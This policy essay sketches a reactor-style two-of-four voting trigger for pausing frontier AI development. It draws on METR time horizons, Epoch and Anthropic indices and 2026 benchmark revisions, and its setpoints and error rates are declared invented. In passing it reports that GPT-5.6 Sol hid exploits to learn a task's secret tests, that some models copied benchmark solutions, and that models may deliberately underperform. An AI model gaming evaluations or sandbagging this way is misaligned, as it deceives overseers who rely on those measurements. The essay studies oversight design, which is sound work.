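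Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than the dispute over METR's report suggests. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and McCandlish defended this by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. But a channel only has to deliver a yes or no vote. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely, so an evaluator could report its vote and keep the reasons confidential. The public would then have to trust the evaluator, which would be easier if a second evaluator had the same access.

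METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it relies on companies for access and free computing. A company that disliked an evaluator's vote could choose not to invite that evaluator back.

A law could take away that choice by requiring audits and giving the auditor a right to the records. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, with automated AI research as one of four subjects. He also called for a government agency that could block dangerous models. Anthropic had backed state bills in California, New York and Illinois that focused on transparency, but Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough.

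In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor under such an accord could check a company's figures, but its vote for a pause would not be dependable if the company could end the arrangement.

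## Voting, testing and bypass for an AI pause trigger

The design below is an original sketch of a vote among four measurements of AI progress, based on the steps that reactor engineers follow. Its setpoints, error rates and deadlines are invented. The four channels are METR's time horizon, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and the measured acceleration of research.

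### A setpoint for each measurement

A setpoint has to be lower than the level people want to avoid, because AI keeps improving while evaluators work. Suppose the designers want a pause before AI systems can do 40-hour tasks. If time horizons double every four months, and it takes three months to test a model, confirm the result and act, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, by then. The setpoint should therefore be about 24 hours.

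Measurement error requires more margin. In a review of its statistical method, METR (2026) says the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mainly because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

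Allowing for a factor of two would lower the setpoint to 12 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had practically reached by February 2026. Designers who add margin for every error may therefore end up with a trigger that has already tripped. A vote lets them set each limit less cautiously, because if one channel fails to trip, another can trip in its place.

The table applies invented setpoints to the readings available in early November 2026.

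| Measurement | Invented setpoint | Reading | Vote for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 24 hours | No reliable reading | Unknown |
| Slope of the Epoch index | 21 points a year | About 14 | No |
| R&D Automation Index | 40% of work led by AI | 26% in August | No |
| Measured acceleration | 1.4 times the earlier pace | About 1.9 times | Yes |

If any two votes can start a pause, the result here depends on how the rules count the unknown reading.

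Because a channel can cast only one vote, the rules must also say whether its setpoint applies to current models or expected ones. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's system card from the day before reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the second covers only a released model.

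Companies bound by the trigger should not be able to change its setpoints. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's own policy since the previous report. The new threshold may be better, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a limit that a company can revise alone.

### The vote, with and without a shared source

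Suppose evaluators read all four channels every quarter, and each channel misses a real crossing with probability 0.2 and signals falsely with probability 0.05. If the channels are independent, a two-out-of-four vote misses 2.7 percent of real crossings and signals falsely in 1.4 percent of quarters, or about once every 18 years.

Now suppose channels A and B share a source and always fail together, as the R&D Automation Index and measured acceleration might if Anthropic's records were wrong. When the pair works, it supplies both votes. The trigger therefore misses a crossing only if the pair fails and at least one of C and D fails too:

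0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072.

A false signal from the pair is enough to start a pause. Otherwise C and D must both signal falsely:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.052.

The shared source makes missed crossings nearly three times as likely and needless pauses nearly four times as likely. Withdrawing a channel can lessen or worsen this effect, depending on the channel.

| Channels in the vote | Missed crossings | False signals per quarter |
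|---|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| A, B, C and D, where A and B share a source | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| B, C and D, with A bypassed | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| A, B and D, with C bypassed | 20% | 5.0% |

With C bypassed, A and B decide every vote, because D can't start a pause alone and A and B can start one without it. The three channels therefore perform exactly like one. Bypassing A instead leaves three independent channels, which miss about half as many crossings and give false signals one-seventh as often.

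The real measurements came close to the bad case in 2026, when the time horizon went out of range and left three measurements, two of which depend on Anthropic's records.

If the designers have to take C out, they could combine A and B into one channel and let either that channel or D start a pause. The trigger would then miss 4 percent of crossings, but it would signal falsely in 9.8 percent of quarters.

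These results depend heavily on the invented error rates. If each channel missed 30 percent of crossings instead of 20, four independent channels would miss 8.4 percent, about three times as many.

### How long a crossing must last

A false 30-millisecond spike in one channel shut down the Indian Point reactor while another channel was in trip. AI measurements change over months, so evaluators have time to repeat a test that gives a surprising result before a pause begins.

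The repeat should use different tasks. In METR's review, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. The model had done especially well on a few public tasks about optimizing AI systems, although Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. Repeating the same tasks would probably have given the higher figure again.

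The designers also have to decide what happens while evaluators repeat the test. If a channel could vote only after two crossings, and the errors in the two tests were independent, its chance of a false signal would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but its chance of a miss would rise from 20 percent to 36 percent. A better rule might count the first crossing immediately and give evaluators 30 days to overturn it with fresh tasks.

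A slope needs a different rule, because one strong model can make progress look faster for a while. The designers could require the higher slope to last two quarters, and also lower the setpoint to make up for the delay.

### Missing and saturated readings

A reactor channel that loses power votes for a trip, but an AI channel can lose its reading in several ways, which shouldn't all trigger the same response.

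Sometimes nobody has measured the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon. METR says it may skip some releases and that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

A reading can also be too uncertain to use. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model hid exploits in some of its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours when it discarded those attempts. A 24-hour setpoint lies inside both intervals.

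A company may also be able to withhold a result. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. In Anthropic's later METR assessment, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. A trigger needs at least that much openness, and it should count a blocked reading as a vote for a pause.

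A model saturates a test when it reaches the top of the test's range. If the top is above the setpoint, the model has crossed the setpoint and the channel should vote for a pause. Similarly, a pressure transmitter at the top of its range would show that the pressure had passed the trip setpoint. But the old time-horizon suite was reliable only up to 16 hours, so saturating it could not show whether a model had reached 24 hours.

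Saturation is worse for a channel that measures the pace of progress. As models approach a perfect score, their scores rise more slowly even if their abilities are still growing quickly, so the channel is less likely to vote for a pause.

The next table compares three ways to count saturated tests when the channels are independent. When two tests are bypassed, it assumes that one vote from the remaining two can start a pause, as in the Westinghouse patent.

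| How the saturated test counts | One saturated: missed / false | Two saturated: missed / false |
|---|---|---|
| As "trip" | 0.8% / 14.3% | A pause starts at once |
| As "bypassed" | 10.4% / 0.7% | 4.0% / 9.8% |
| As "no trip" | 10.4% / 0.7% | 36% / 0.25% |

If one test is saturated, marking it "bypassed" or "no trip" gives the same odds of a pause, since either way two of the other three channels must vote for one. If two tests are saturated, marking both "no trip" makes the trigger miss more than a third of real crossings. Marking a saturated test "no trip" also makes it look like evidence that progress is slow. Bypass is better when the setpoint is above the test's range, as long as somebody has a deadline for replacing the test.

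### Benchmark revisions as bypasses

A benchmark under repair, like a reactor channel under test, may give a reading that does not reflect what it is supposed to measure. Three benchmark revisions in 2026 show how this could affect a pause trigger.

On March 3, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. An extra term had made the curves too shallow, which exaggerated the strongest models' horizons. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. If the full 20 percent applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon would have been about 15 hours before the correction and 12 afterward. A channel with a 13-hour setpoint would then have voted for a pause on February 20, when METR added the model, and withdrawn its vote 11 days later.

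Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took longer. On May 11, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised corrected scores but gave no date. It released the new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 32 days later. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original set.

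According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. A model could therefore have crossed a fixed setpoint without improving. FrontierMath would also need closer supervision as a channel, because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

In the third case, the replacement turned out to be faulty. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended another coding test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and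 found 200 broken. Software engineers reviewed the same tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken.

Some of the broken tasks rejected correct work, while others accepted incomplete work. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 percent, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

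One possible reason, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, is that some models had copied solutions from the projects' past code changes. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in June. The switch raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, so a trigger with a setpoint of 70 would have tripped solely because the test changed.

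Before a revised test rejoins the vote, evaluators should rerun older models on it and convert the setpoint to the new scale. Epoch AI reran older models on a small scale in January, after finding faults that affected two problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says Epoch regraded the existing answers to one problem and, for the other, reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on that tier.

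### Limits on withdrawing a measurement

Reactor rules limit how many channels can be out and for how long. An AI trigger could have four similar limits:

- Only one measurement may be out at a time. If two of the other three share a source, they count as one channel, and one vote is enough to start a pause.
- Whoever withdraws the measurement announces the fault, the last valid reading and the deadline on the same day.
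- The measurement, or a tested replacement, returns within 60 days.
- If the deadline passes, the measurement counts as a vote for a pause.

Epoch's 32-day revision would have met the deadline, but METR's replacement of its saturated tasks would not have. METR warned on May 8 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable and released an updated measurement on November 20, 196 days later. At one doubling every four months, horizons would have tripled in that time. METR (2026) had called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, so a rule requiring work on a replacement to start then could have shortened the gap.

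If the channels are independent, a single 196-day bypass in a year raises the average chance of missing a crossing from 2.7 to 6.8 percent, and a 60-day bypass raises it to 4.0 percent.

The fourth limit would have mattered in 2026. The time horizon would have counted as a vote for a pause from July 7. With the invented setpoints, the measured acceleration of 1.9 would have counted as the second vote when METR published it on November 5. An understaffed evaluator could therefore have helped start a pause without finding anything dangerous.

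Counting one channel as "trip" has a serious drawback, because it raises the chance of a false signal to 14.3 percent a quarter, or about one needless pause every 21 months. But without this default, a company that wanted to avoid a pause would benefit from every delay in replacing the test. The default gives companies a reason to pay for harder tests before the old ones stop being useful.

The body that withdraws measurements should be independent of the companies and should decide before it sees how a revision changes the vote. Withdrawing a measurement should never cancel its earlier vote. Almost any benchmark has a minor fault, and someone could otherwise end an unwelcome pause by finding it.

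### Who must act on the result

A reactor's trip breakers open without anyone's approval, but an AI pause trigger needs an organization that can stop the work and exact instructions on what to stop.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes principles for a law. Under these principles, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports, regulators could block a model's commercial release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but the essay gives no values for them.

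Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. An extension would suit the trigger because it interrupts the process by which one AI system speeds up the development of the next. Two votes could extend the wait automatically until the company met the conditions for ending it.

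Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that covers research on improving future models' capabilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes this wait as a "control rod" for the automation loop. Unlike a reactor trip, the wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, regardless of what is measured.

Fourteen days would allow time for one METR evaluation at best, with no time to repeat it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the fourteen-day offer wholly inadequate. If, as he supposes, full self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to become dangerous, a fourteen-day wait for each would add only 84 days in total.

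Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A pause trigger could not depend on an action that the company was free to stop.

Ending an AI pause requires a separate test because the measurements that started it will not fall back below their setpoints. Reactor pressure normally falls after a trip, but a model's capabilities stay the same during a pause. The test could follow Amodei's idea of checkpoints, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, where a model that reaches a defined capability threshold needs evidence of specific safety properties before work can continue.

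### What a proof test would be

A proof test gives a channel a known input and checks whether it produces the right vote. The simplest equivalent for AI is to rerun an evaluation on a model whose score is already known. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes checking the test setup this way, by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

The match was good evidence that the Center had set up the test correctly, but it could not reveal the broken tasks because both organizations had used the same ones. A reactor's functional test has a similar gap because it does not include the transmitter.

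A second evaluator could test more of the channel by running its own tasks on the same model, without knowing the first result or which company made the model. The two evaluators would then be less likely to make the same error.

Showing that a channel works near its setpoint would be harder, because no model has a known 24-hour horizon. Evaluators could feed artificial pass and fail results into the analysis and check whether it produced a vote. To test the tasks and graders as well, they could have skilled people complete long tasks and submit the work as a model's. They could also train a model to do badly on purpose and check whether the channel detected it.

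The final action also needs a test, because the steps after the vote can fail. In a drill, a company could be ordered to halt one AI training run for an hour, with no warning to the staff who run it. Outside evaluators would time the shutdown and check for copies still running.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Pressure has an agreed unit, and staff can check a transmitter's reading against a gauge. But researchers still disagree about what counts as faster AI progress, and even about whether cheating on a task counts as success.

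Reactor designers also have long records of trips and failures, but no AI trigger has ever had to respond to a real crossing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a trigger misses fewer than 20 percent of crossings, its designers would need 14 real crossings without a miss. After one miss, society might not get a second trial, let alone 14. Even showing that a channel signals falsely in less than 5 percent of quarters would take nearly 15 years of independent quarterly readings without a false signal.

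An AI channel is also slow. A reactor can trip within seconds of a bad reading, while an AI evaluation takes weeks and may lead to months of argument. A channel that slow may be fast enough if the pace of AI progress doubles over a year, but it would be little help if an AI system improved itself to a dangerous level in a few days.

An AI evaluation that can stop a profitable project gives companies a reason to train for the test or delay it, whereas installing a gauge doesn't change the pressure in a reactor. Models may also cheat without being asked. A more varied set of tasks makes cheating and training for the test harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations for METR staff to grade. The staff found none of the AI designs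 useful. A model can't pass a task like that by finding a hidden answer key, but the score depends on people's judgment and will be harder to reproduce.

### A vote, a single limit or expert judgment

A vote may still be worth using because each measurement is so unreliable. Suppose a single channel has the error rates in the example and its errors follow a bell curve. Lowering its setpoint until it missed only 2.7 percent of crossings would raise its false signals to about 29 percent. A vote among four independent channels would also miss 2.7 percent, but with only 1.4 percent false signals. Even with a shared pair, when the vote would miss 7.2 percent, it would signal falsely about a third as often as a single channel with the same miss rate.

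A vote also makes people agree on the rules before they know which company will cross a limit first. A company can then dispute one measurement without automatically stopping the pause.

But a vote loses most of this advantage if the channels share their main errors. A single conservative limit would then be easier to understand and enforce. One example is a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before any much more capable model can help build its successor. The wait would not depend on a precise score, so a saturated test would matter less. However, it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and someone would still have to decide which models were "much more capable".

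Expert judgment can handle situations the rules don't cover. METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. In a strict vote, the time horizon would have counted only as a missing reading. But experts can disagree over the same evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. An expert who depends on a company for access may also find it hard to call for a pause.

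Reactor operators can trip the reactor by hand, but they cannot block the automatic high-pressure trip. Similarly, an AI trigger could let experts start a pause when fewer than two measurements had voted for one, but not cancel a pause that the vote had started.
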